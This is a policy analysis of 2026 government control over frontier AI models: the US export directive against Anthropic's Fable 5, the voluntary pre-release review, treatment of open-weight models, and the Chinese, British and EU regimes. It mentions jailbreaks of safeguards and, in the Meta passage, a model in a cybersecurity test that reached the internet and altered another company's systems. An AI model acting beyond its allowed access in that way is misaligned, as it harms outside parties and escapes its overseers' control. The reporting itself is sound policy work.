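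Officials put more of the blame on Anthropic. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's response to the problems had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another official told Axios, according to Transformer, that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. This official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems.

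That last reason would justify delaying any model of similar ability, however good its safeguards. It also doesn't fit how the dispute ended. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had improved the safeguards, and nobody has shown that the government's systems were secure by then.

Before the launch, Anthropic had also let American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers attack Fable 5's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. This testing didn't prevent a confrontation afterwards. A developer may reasonably doubt the value of a government review if officials can reverse its result three days after launch, but a review that could never be reopened would also be dangerous.

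### How an export rule became a general ban

Under U.S. export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The directive therefore applied to foreign customers in the United States as well as abroad, and to Anthropic's foreign employees.

Commerce can also act against one company without writing a public rule. The Mondaq analysis compares the directive with "is informed" letters, in which the department tells an exporter that a specific product now needs a licence. Nvidia received such letters in 2025 about chips for China. According to Mondaq and Protect Democracy, the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

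Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so the ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone. Transformer's article argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted it. A future ban on foreigners might not affect everyone, because Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need nationality checks.

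If developers can separate Americans from foreigners, a similar directive would leave a model available to hundreds of millions of people in the United States, including criminals. The export power would then be less useful for withdrawing a dangerous model and more useful for denying a good one to other countries. Officials would need a different law to stop a model for everyone.

To get its models back, Anthropic added a filter that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts thought well of the old safeguards, whose weakness had supposedly justified the directive.

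On the day Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic published a list of commitments. It will give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also lend officials technical staff, provide computing power for government tests, warn officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and join Gold Eagle. Some of these commitments continued earlier work, and Anthropic had already asked for stronger regulation. But the commitments go well beyond the 30 days of access in the executive order, and Anthropic announced them under heavy pressure.

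Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for judging jailbreaks. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. An agreed scale might have prevented part of the June dispute, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools would score low on the first measure. Officials would still need their own testers to check the scores, because developers would be scoring jailbreaks of their own models.

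### Whether this amounts to licensing

Writing for the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that these steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. Officials now set the standards, influence who gets a model early and affect when the public gets it. Conner sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later release, and OpenAI agreed to limit its own model two weeks after seeing that action.

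The institute opposes Trump on most things, but people with different politics have reached similar conclusions. According to Roytburg and Nolan, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, has argued that the country has an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market research institute, told Semafor that the administration was building a de facto licensing regime in private.

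The White House's denial is hard to reconcile with what Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said about Fable 5. He wrote publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In a letter of 30 June, he told the company that a licence was "no longer required" to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had therefore needed a licence for 18 days, at least for foreign users.

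The denial is more accurate for GPT-5.6. No one has produced an order to OpenAI, and the company describes its decision as cooperation. Whether it was free to refuse depends on what would have happened if it had, and the only evidence is Anthropic's case. If the official quoted in Transformer is right, Anthropic rejected a request to pause, released its models and lost them three days later. One case with a disputed cause isn't enough to show that officials would punish another refusal. But a sensible company would take the possibility seriously, so even a request puts pressure on it to comply.

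If a developer turned down a review, released its model and suffered no consequences, that would be good evidence for the White House's position. This may already have happened, but nobody outside the process would know because companies don't have to reveal whether they took part.

Conner doesn't oppose government power over dangerous models, and accepts that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate. Conner proposes that Congress let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override, and worries partly that a president could use secret discretion to favour friends and punish opponents. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain,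 whose institute had helped test Fable 5 before its release.

### The law behind each instrument

Testing agreements are voluntary, so they need no special law. The executive order doesn't need one either, as long as participation is voluntary, because a president can tell agencies to invite companies to a review. The order cites only the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws, and Protect Democracy says the government has named no statute authorizing either the framework or Gold Eagle. The 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information protects companies that take part in the clearinghouse but doesn't set one up.

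The legal position would change if officials penalised a company for declining an informal request. They would have no statute to rely on if the company challenged them under the major questions doctrine, but the company would first have to show that it had been penalised. An informal request leaves little for a judge to examine, particularly when the company agrees to it and wants good relations with the officials who made it.

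The export directive has a stronger legal basis. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive broad discretion over technology that affects national security, and it exempts most such decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A court might still ask whether people who send questions to a hosted model have received an export, since the weights never leave the developer's computers. It might also ask whether Commerce was really controlling exports if the aim was to take the model away from Americans too.

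No court has answered either question. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, which got its models back in less than three weeks but left the department's reading of the law unchallenged. Legion, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued over its loss of access, but the government could argue that the case is moot because Commerce has lifted the controls. Protect Democracy is suing for access to documents, so even a complete victory would reveal the rules without settling whether the government may enforce them.

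## How the United States treats open-weight models

Officials can't use a letter like the one to Anthropic to withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. To influence such models, they can test them, support American ones, decide which ones the government buys, make companies disclose which ones they use, or pressure the websites and cloud companies that supply them. By late 2026 the US government was testing models and had restricted some of its own purchases, but it had not adopted most of the tougher ideas.

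### The 2024 advice to watch and wait

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order asking the Commerce Department to consider whether the government should limit the publication of powerful models' weights. The department's telecommunications agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), took up the question and received 332 public comments. Its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*, concluded that the evidence was not good enough to show that restrictions were warranted, or that they never would be. The agency advised the government to collect more evidence, measure how long open models take to match closed ones, and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew.

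The report's most influential idea is marginal risk, meaning the risk that published weights add to what people could already do. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- It is greater with published weights than with a closed model.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or much smaller AI models.
- It comes from future models, over and above those already public.

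Suppose a new open-weight model explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium. If a search engine finds the same instructions, the model fails the second condition and adds no marginal risk. If an open-weight model from last year gives the same explanation, the new model fails the third condition.

The third condition is practical, because a restriction can do little about weights that are already public. But it also lets each release raise the baseline for the next. Suppose officials block any model that raises an attacker's chance of success by more than 5 percentage points over the best model already available. Ten successive releases that each add 4 points would all pass, and together they would add 40. NTIA saw part of this problem and warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. To act on that warning, officials would also need a fixed limit that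 doesn't move with each release.

The agency also acknowledged that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model might arrive only after its release. That is a good argument for testing open-weight models before publication. Two years later, the government set up a programme of pre-release tests that left out open-weight models.

### Support on paper and in practice

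The Trump administration moved from monitoring open models to promoting them. Its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 (text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) gives much the same reasons as the open letter did a year later: independence from closed suppliers, control over sensitive data, and research that needs access to the weights. It also cites the "geostrategic value" of American models becoming the world's standard. The plan leaves the decision to publish to the developer and sets no level of danger at which official support would end.

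Most of the plan's recommended actions for open models concern computing power. Start-ups and universities that need a lot of it often have to sign long contracts with the largest cloud companies. The plan proposes a market in which they could buy computing power for immediate use or reserve it in advance, as traders do with commodities. It would also expand the National AI Research Resource. NTIA, which had earlier advised the government to monitor open models, would encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt them.

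Two weeks later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). Funding has come more slowly. In August 2026 the NSF, the federal science funding agency, announced $100 million for up to ten regional computing hubs. The program's stated aim is scientific research, so any help for open models is indirect. Ten equal shares would be $10 million each, which might pay for adapting a model but not for training a rival to Kimi.

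The same month, the White House published a national security technology strategy that named 15 critical areas and listed 12 subfields of AI and autonomy. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the strategy's 24 pages never mention open-weight models. The omission doesn't prove that policy had changed, since the strategy describes its lists as incomplete and the White House still had to produce a separate AI plan. But the strategy gives officials no reason to spend money on open models.

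What open-weight developers have mostly received from the administration is freedom from interference, and they got more of it that August.

### The exemption of August 2026

The pre-release framework that officials explained to companies on 4 August exempts Nvidia and other American developers of open-weight models. Ramkumar (2026) reported the exemption in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, as did Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in the Politico article *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

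Chinese open-weight models are also outside the framework, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. That probably makes little difference, because Moonshot was unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model anyway. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of the American coverage by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that an exempt model might face review later if its abilities improved sharply. The framework is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes such a rule.

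Officials have said little about their reasons. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director and the most senior official to comment publicly that day, told a security conference that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" to play and that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. The second point explains why the administration prefers a voluntary review to a regulation, but not why that review should skip open models. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University, writing in Tech Policy Press, gives much of the credit to lobbying by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. They were opposing rumoured restrictions on Chinese models, and MacCarthy thinks they won more than they should have.

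A better argument for the exemption is based on marginal risk. If open-weight models trail closed ones, officials will already have seen each level of hacking ability in a closed model and had some months to prepare, so they would learn less from testing the open model that follows. The argument fails if an open-weight model takes the lead in something dangerous, which was a real possibility. Less than three weeks before the White House meeting, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Coding ability partly overlaps with hacking ability.

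Meta is MacCarthy's best example of how odd the line is. During a cybersecurity test, the company's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, weeks after it had put the model on sale. It was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would exempt that version from review under the reported rule. Ramkumar's sources thought that Meta might not have to submit its closed models either, because they might not count as state of the art. But a company with stronger models could also avoid review by publishing their weights, and nobody can undo that kind of release.

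MacCarthy also thinks the exemption gives up leverage, because China would have a reason to cooperate on safety if every model had to pass American tests to be sold in the United States. The strength of that reason would depend on how much Chinese developers earn there. Moonshot would lose its American customers for hosted models under a ban, but it earns nothing directly from people who download the weights.

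### What CAISI has found in Chinese models

CAISI can download a published model's weights and run whatever tests it likes without permission from developers such as Moonshot or DeepSeek. In this respect, open models are easier to supervise than closed ones. The Action Plan required CAISI to examine leading Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions, and CAISI has also measured their general ability.

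In May 2026 it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. In July it found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about six months older, and called GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. The National Law Review reports both results, which are the kind of measurement that NTIA had asked for in 2024. Two models from different companies are too few to show a trend. The gap may have shrunk from eight months to six because Z.ai is better than DeepSeek, rather than because Chinese developers in general were catching up.

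CAISI found in 2025 that most jailbreak attempts on DeepSeek's most secure model succeeded. Officials can use a model's lag in months to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare for wider access to an ability, while a jailbreak score is more useful to a company choosing a model for its customers, which can add its own filters. Neither test gives the government a head start, because CAISI begins its work when everyone else can also download the model.

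### Threats, plans and actual rules

The release of Kimi K3 in July prompted the toughest statements. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Kratsios said on 22 July that Moonshot might have run a covert platform for large-scale distillation of American models and trained on advanced systems it was not authorised to obtain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also mentions the idea of holding companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The table shows how far the main proposals had progressed by late November.

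| Measure | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on DeepSeek in the systems of federal civilian agencies | In force; the order became public in October |
| Limits on Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips | Announced in November as an interim final rule |
| Sanctions on Chinese developers for distillation | Threatened in July, not imposed |
| Liability for companies that host Chinese models | Discussed, not adopted |
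| Public disclosure by companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion |
| Ban on all Chinese models in federal systems and contracts | Recommended by two House committee chairs |

The DeepSeek order binds only federal agencies, so DeepSeek can still supply everyone else in the country. It also names only one developer. In September, Reuters found that a government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations, even though the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology (The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*).

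Purchasing rules are officials' strongest control over open models. A government can tell its own agencies which models to use without proving that a model is illegal or finding everyone who has a copy. Extending these rules to contractors would be harder. Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A contractor whose programmers used Composer 2 might break a ban on Chinese models without knowing it.

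Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese AI. The aim was to discourage the practice without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

Such a rule would cost little to administer, but officials would have to decide what counts as use. Companies could avoid a rule that covered only models taken directly from a Chinese developer by using an American product built on one. If the rule covered every descendant of a Chinese model, many companies would struggle to find out what they had to report, since about 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face start from Qwen. Publicity would also matter more to a well-known company like Airbnb than to a little-known software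 supplier.

### The House investigation

Republicans Andrew Garbarino, chair of the House homeland security committee, and John Moolenaar, chair of the House select committee on China, called for a wider federal ban. They began investigating in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, added the delivery company DoorDash to the investigation in July, and published their report on 20 November.

All three companies told the committees that they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and that Chinese models did well on each. Airbnb, which uses Qwen in customer support, said closed models gave it "limited flexibility", whereas it could adapt an open-weight model as it liked. Uren notes the report's finding that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, the small unit of text by which providers charge. That figure is the extreme case and applies to models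 that companies rent through a service. The committees did not calculate the cost of running an open-weight model on a company's own machines.

Uren found the report "a bit handwavy" about the security risks. It warns that the dangers grow as Chinese models improve and that ordinary evaluations might miss them, which is true of AI models from any country. DoorDash's precautions are more informative. The company treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. It accepts only secure file formats and checks each file's cryptographic hash, a code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash can show that DoorDash has the same file that Moonshot published, but not whether Moonshot trained a harmful behaviour into the model, so the other precautions have to deal with that risk.

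The report makes 12 recommendations. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists several restrictions besides the federal ban. Operators of critical infrastructure would remove Chinese models from sensitive functions, and nobody could spend federal cybersecurity grants on them.

Uren's favorite recommendation is to build an American alternative. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* describes a "national American open-weight initiative" with public computing power, shared evaluation facilities, and "lawful access" to leading American models for training. American developers would then have permission to use those models for training, which officials accuse Moonshot of doing without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to agree to this access or be compelled to provide it, since it would help other companies build cheaper competitors to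 their products.

The order in which Congress and the administration acted on these recommendations would matter, because if restrictions came first, a company with no good open American model would have to pay for a closed one. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", which suggests that political pressure alone can have some effect. But Cursor can give up Kimi more easily than Airbnb can give up Qwen, because its owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models. Amazon gave such companies another option when it released Ergo on 1 December, and how many of them switch will be an early test of whether they used Chinese models only because they were cheap.

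### Where export controls still work

The Biden administration issued export controls in January 2025, shortly before leaving office, on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later retraining. The rule excluded weights that counted as "published", according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). Many open-weight models would qualify, depending on their licence terms. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration was not enforcing the rule.

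The letter to Anthropic in June 2026 relied on different powers. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies them as the emerging-technologies section of the 2018 export law and a regulation meant to keep American products from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Both require a person to get a licence before handing something over. Once the weights are on a public website, people abroad can copy them without asking anyone.

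Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, "but only at the right chokepoints". The obvious one is before publication, when an American developer still has the only copies and the Commerce Department could at least try to send it a letter like the one Anthropic received. After publication, officials have to act through the companies that store and run the model. MacCarthy points out that an American ban could reach Hugging Face and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

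How much that would achieve depends partly on the model's size. NTIA observed that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal orders can reach them. People can run small models at home. The French company Mistral once released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. An order to Hugging Face would not have removed the copies shared that way.

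MacCarthy accepts that some people would still get hold of a banned model, but expects that a ban would drive it underground and that ordinary businesses would not use it. This is a good answer to the concern that American companies depend too much on China, but a poor one to the concern about skilled hackers, who are used to finding such things.

An article in Just Security raises a different objection. To obey export controls, a developer would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted the weights, and the model would no longer be open.

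Export controls are an awkward tool against Kimi or Qwen because those models are coming into the country. The controls can only make it harder for Chinese companies to get the chips to train the next version. The interim rule of November, which is meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely, works this way. It doesn't affect existing models, but it also doesn't require officials to retrieve anything from anyone's computer.

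### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

A ban on publishing weights would also raise First Amendment questions, and lawyers on both sides start from the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. The government controlled the export of encryption, and the State Department refused him permission to share the program's source code or even his paper about it, so he sued.

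Rozenshtein (2024) describes what happened next in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. A district court held that both the paper and the source code were speech. It suggested that object code, the ones and zeros a computer produces from source code in order to run it, was speech too. The appeals court agreed only about source code, because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the court could rule again, so the most famous precedent for the claim that code is speech has no legal force.

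Other courts still adopted its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court protected encryption source code as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court decided that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did and restricted expression only incidentally.

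Rozenshtein argues that weights are much more like object code than source code. A programmer can read and understand a short program, but even an expert learns nothing from looking at billions of weights without running the model or analysing it by computer. People can learn from studying weights, but selling padlocks isn't a form of speech just because people can learn how a padlock works by taking one apart.

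Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. Someone might publish weights to protest regulation, or a ban might stop people from using a model at all, which could violate their own rights. He thinks the second problem would be rare because most people use models that a company hosts. It would be more serious if the government also barred American companies from hosting the model, since users would then have no way to use it.

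Another article in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models have a claim to be treated as "pure speech" because they are made from human expression and model it. A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, its most demanding test. The difficulty is that this argument relies on what went into the weights, whereas the encryption cases were decided on whether people use the code to communicate with each other.

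In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unsettled whether the First Amendment protects model weights, but advises lawmakers to build free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. This would place little burden on the government, since the safeguards that courts look for would also help developers plan. The reason for a ban could matter as much as the legal status of weights. If officials blocked a model because it could break into power stations, they could cite *Corley* and argue that they were regulating what the model does. Their case would be much weaker if they blocked a Chinese model because of its answers about the Communist Party, which the Action Plan told CAISI to test.

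## How China, Britain, the European Union and others strike the balance

American officials negotiate with a few closed developers and leave most open-weight models alone. This is easier for the United States than for other countries because the leading closed developers are American. The table compares which developers five governments deal with, what they ask for, and how they treat open-weight models.

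| Government | Which developers | What it asks of them | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mainly the closed companies with testing agreements | Early access for tests; limits on release in some cases | Outside the pre-release review |
| China | Every company offering generative AI to the Chinese public | Security assessment and registration before launch | Encouraged so far; licences proposed for the strongest models |
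| Britain | Leading companies that agree to cooperate | Access for testing, with no legal duty to give it | No special rules |
| European Union | Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market | Documents from most; risk management from the strongest | Lighter duties, except for the strongest models |
| South Korea | A few domestic teams, chosen by competition | An independently built model, in return for public support | Competing teams have published theirs |

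### How China registers AI services

Chinese regulators want to know who is offering AI to the public before anyone can use it. They began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended registration to generative AI in 2023. Every generative AI service open to the public now needs a security assessment and registration, as Loesel explains in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026).

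A company tests its own service and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can run further tests before the national office adds the service to a public list. A technical standard of February 2024 required a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it shouldn't answer, many of them political, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it should answer. The second requirement stopped a company from passing with a model that refused everything.

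According to Loesel, regulators later began withholding approval until they were satisfied that a model was safe and agreed with "core socialist values", which turned registration into licensing. Loesel works for the James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, and cited China to warn against American reviews. But The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) also describes Chinese AI companies as working under a licensing regime.

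China's regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, rather than limiting itself to a handful of companies. It knows who runs each service and can keep any of them off the Chinese market, which gives it some of the control that American advocates hope to get from having only a few developers. But this system takes many officials to run, and the 2024 standard mainly covered the content models generate and had little to do with hacking or weapons.

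The registration rules apply to services in China, not to someone in Brazil who downloads Qwen and runs it at home. The Chinese government could therefore control what its own public saw while Chinese companies published model weights for the rest of the world.

### Why Beijing has supported open weights

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He also called for laws, technical monitoring and early-warning systems to keep AI "secure and controllable" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*).

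Readers disagree about how the passages on open source and security in Xi's speech fit together. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* says Xi encouraged open source without conditions, while China's planning ministry tied it to compliance systems. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, predicts that openness and security will become harder to reconcile as Chinese models improve. The speech attaches no conditions to open source, but its passage on security covers all AI, so officials could quote it in support of open source with or without conditions.

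China has practical reasons to publish weights. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors China had only 5 percent of America's computing power. Publishing a model lets developers around the world improve it, which partly makes up for the shortage. Chinese chipmakers can also use the weights to adjust their products to run the model well, which reduces China's dependence on Nvidia.

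Chinese companies have their own reasons for releasing open models. A product director at Z.ai said the company's main model was not open in 2024, but the success of DeepSeek's open R1 model changed Z.ai's leaders' minds. The director added that American customers wouldn't accept a service hosted by a Chinese company, so Z.ai had to release open models to enter that market. ByteDance, however, keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has published most Qwen models but kept Qwen 3 Max for paying customers.

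Beijing's security argument for open weights is close to the one Dahlgren made for the Pentagon, and it applies even to domestic suppliers. A closed Chinese model would keep data in the country and let officials inspect it, but its owner could still cut off a ministry's access.

Cheung and Wang also interviewed a senior engineer at Z.ai, who thought publishing models added little danger because most people lack the computers to run the largest ones at a threatening scale. Z.ai publishes its models, so it benefits from this view. The argument is stronger for mass attacks than for a single break-in, because a criminal group could rent enough computing power to carry out a single break-in.

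### China's proposed limits

By summer 2026 the Chinese government was considering restrictions on the strongest models. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of regulation at a meeting organised by the Supreme People's Court in May. Developers would only need to file basic open-source models with a regulator. Frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment, and the most sensitive models would normally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted a ban on publishing any model that could help make the components of chemical or biological weapons.

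China's Commerce Ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to Chinese AI models. The talks covered open and closed models, including unreleased ones, according to The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models*, which summarises a Reuters report based on three unnamed people. CNAS adds that the options went as far as barring public release.

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry published a draft. It would add 40 technologies to China's list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm, counts six AI technologies that nobody could export and 17 that would need a licence. A developer would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a large model that met any one of three tests:

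- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, meaning individual weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten for performance, use, safety or some other measure.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model was thought to have met the first test by 20 October, but that Kimi K3 and three others met the second. The third test is the vaguest. The draft doesn't name a ranking organisation, so a fairly weak model might need a licence just because many people use it.

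The outright bans deal with more specific dangers. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the banned exports include AI that writes and disguises malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. Anyone abroad can download published weights, so a ban on exporting such a model would in practice stop its developer from publishing it.

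The draft may change little for most open-weight models. It would exempt technology that is already public, and a ministry spokesperson said new open-source releases could get automatic licences and go ahead once registered, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. But China has no established procedure for automatic licences in technology exports. The equivalent for imported goods usually takes ten working days, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Colville expects the ministry to monitor open releases more than obstruct them, although it could later use the same procedure to delay or block one.

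Part of the draft is already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including licences that let foreigners use a model's weights. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, so the interim rule evidently hasn't stopped companies from releasing leading models. ChinaTalk pointed out that companies had an incentive to publish before the final rules.

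The public could comment until 15 November. Five days later, Akin wrote that the scope of the controls was still unsettled. CNews' *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026), a Russian report that cites Reuters, says officials could approve the controls before the end of the year.

The draft is almost the reverse of American policy, which restricted foreigners' use of Anthropic's hosted models in June but has not restricted published weights. Beijing would let foreigners keep using Chinese models through websites and cloud services but would control the transfer of the strongest weights, which suits companies that want to earn money from hosting. ChinaTalk classes the rule on frontier models as mainly about protecting intellectual property, and the rules on hacking as mainly about state security. The proposed licences are therefore weak evidence that Beijing now considers open weights too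 dangerous in themselves.

### Britain tests by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. Its staff test advanced models for dangerous abilities, study safeguards and advise ministers. The institute has no legal power to demand a model from a developer, delay a release, order a fix or fine a company that ignores its advice.

Developers cooperate partly because the institute's testers are good at finding problems. For example, they helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. A company can fix the weaknesses they find privately, and it can tell customers that a government tested the product. But if a company decides a test would take too long or might embarrass it, the institute can do little except ask again or tell ministers.

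The British government has also signed memoranda of understanding with companies, including Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI that July and Google DeepMind in December. The memoranda, which aren't legally binding, combine work on AI security with plans to use the companies' products in public services, and OpenAI's also mentions investment in data centres. The department that oversees the testing therefore wants the same companies' technology and money. Nobody has shown that this has influenced a test result, but it gives ministers a reason to avoid a public dispute.

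British testers could also lose access to a model they had helped to test if the US government issued another order like the one in June, because they are foreign nationals under American export law.

Like CAISI, the institute can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but it usually starts only after release. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* quotes a joint American and British analysis which found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The analysis also rated leading Chinese models well below the best American ones at hacking. Those findings help people defend their systems, but Britain has no agreement with Moonshot for early access to its next model.

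### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The EU relies on law. Its AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Since 2 August 2025, the developer of a new model has had to do four things:

- keep technical documents that officials can ask to see
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
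- publish a summary of the training data

Developers of models that were on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, but keep these duties for general-purpose models.

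Open-source developers are exempt from the first two requirements if they publish the weights and information about the model's design, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The summary gives outsiders some information they can't recover from the weights, but much less than they would need to repeat the training.

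This relief ends when a model has "systemic risk", which roughly means that it is among the most capable models and could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue against the label. The Commission can also apply the label to a model below the threshold. Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The duty to protect against theft fits open weights as badly here as it does in the FRONTIER Act.

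The European compute threshold is a tenth of the Chinese one. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the most heavily trained Chinese models used about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is twice the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but a fifth of the amount that would bring a model under Beijing's compute test. Moonshot or Alibaba could therefore publish a model that receives no relief in Europe for being open.

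The EU may not be able to make every developer comply. The Commission can ask for information, run its own evaluation of a model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. These powers are stronger over Google, which earns a great deal in Europe, than over a Chinese company that gives its model away and has no European office.

The Act doesn't require a government test or approval before release, so it is milder than a licence in this respect. It also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers but has no responsibility for intelligence or military operations.

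### Countries that pay for their own models

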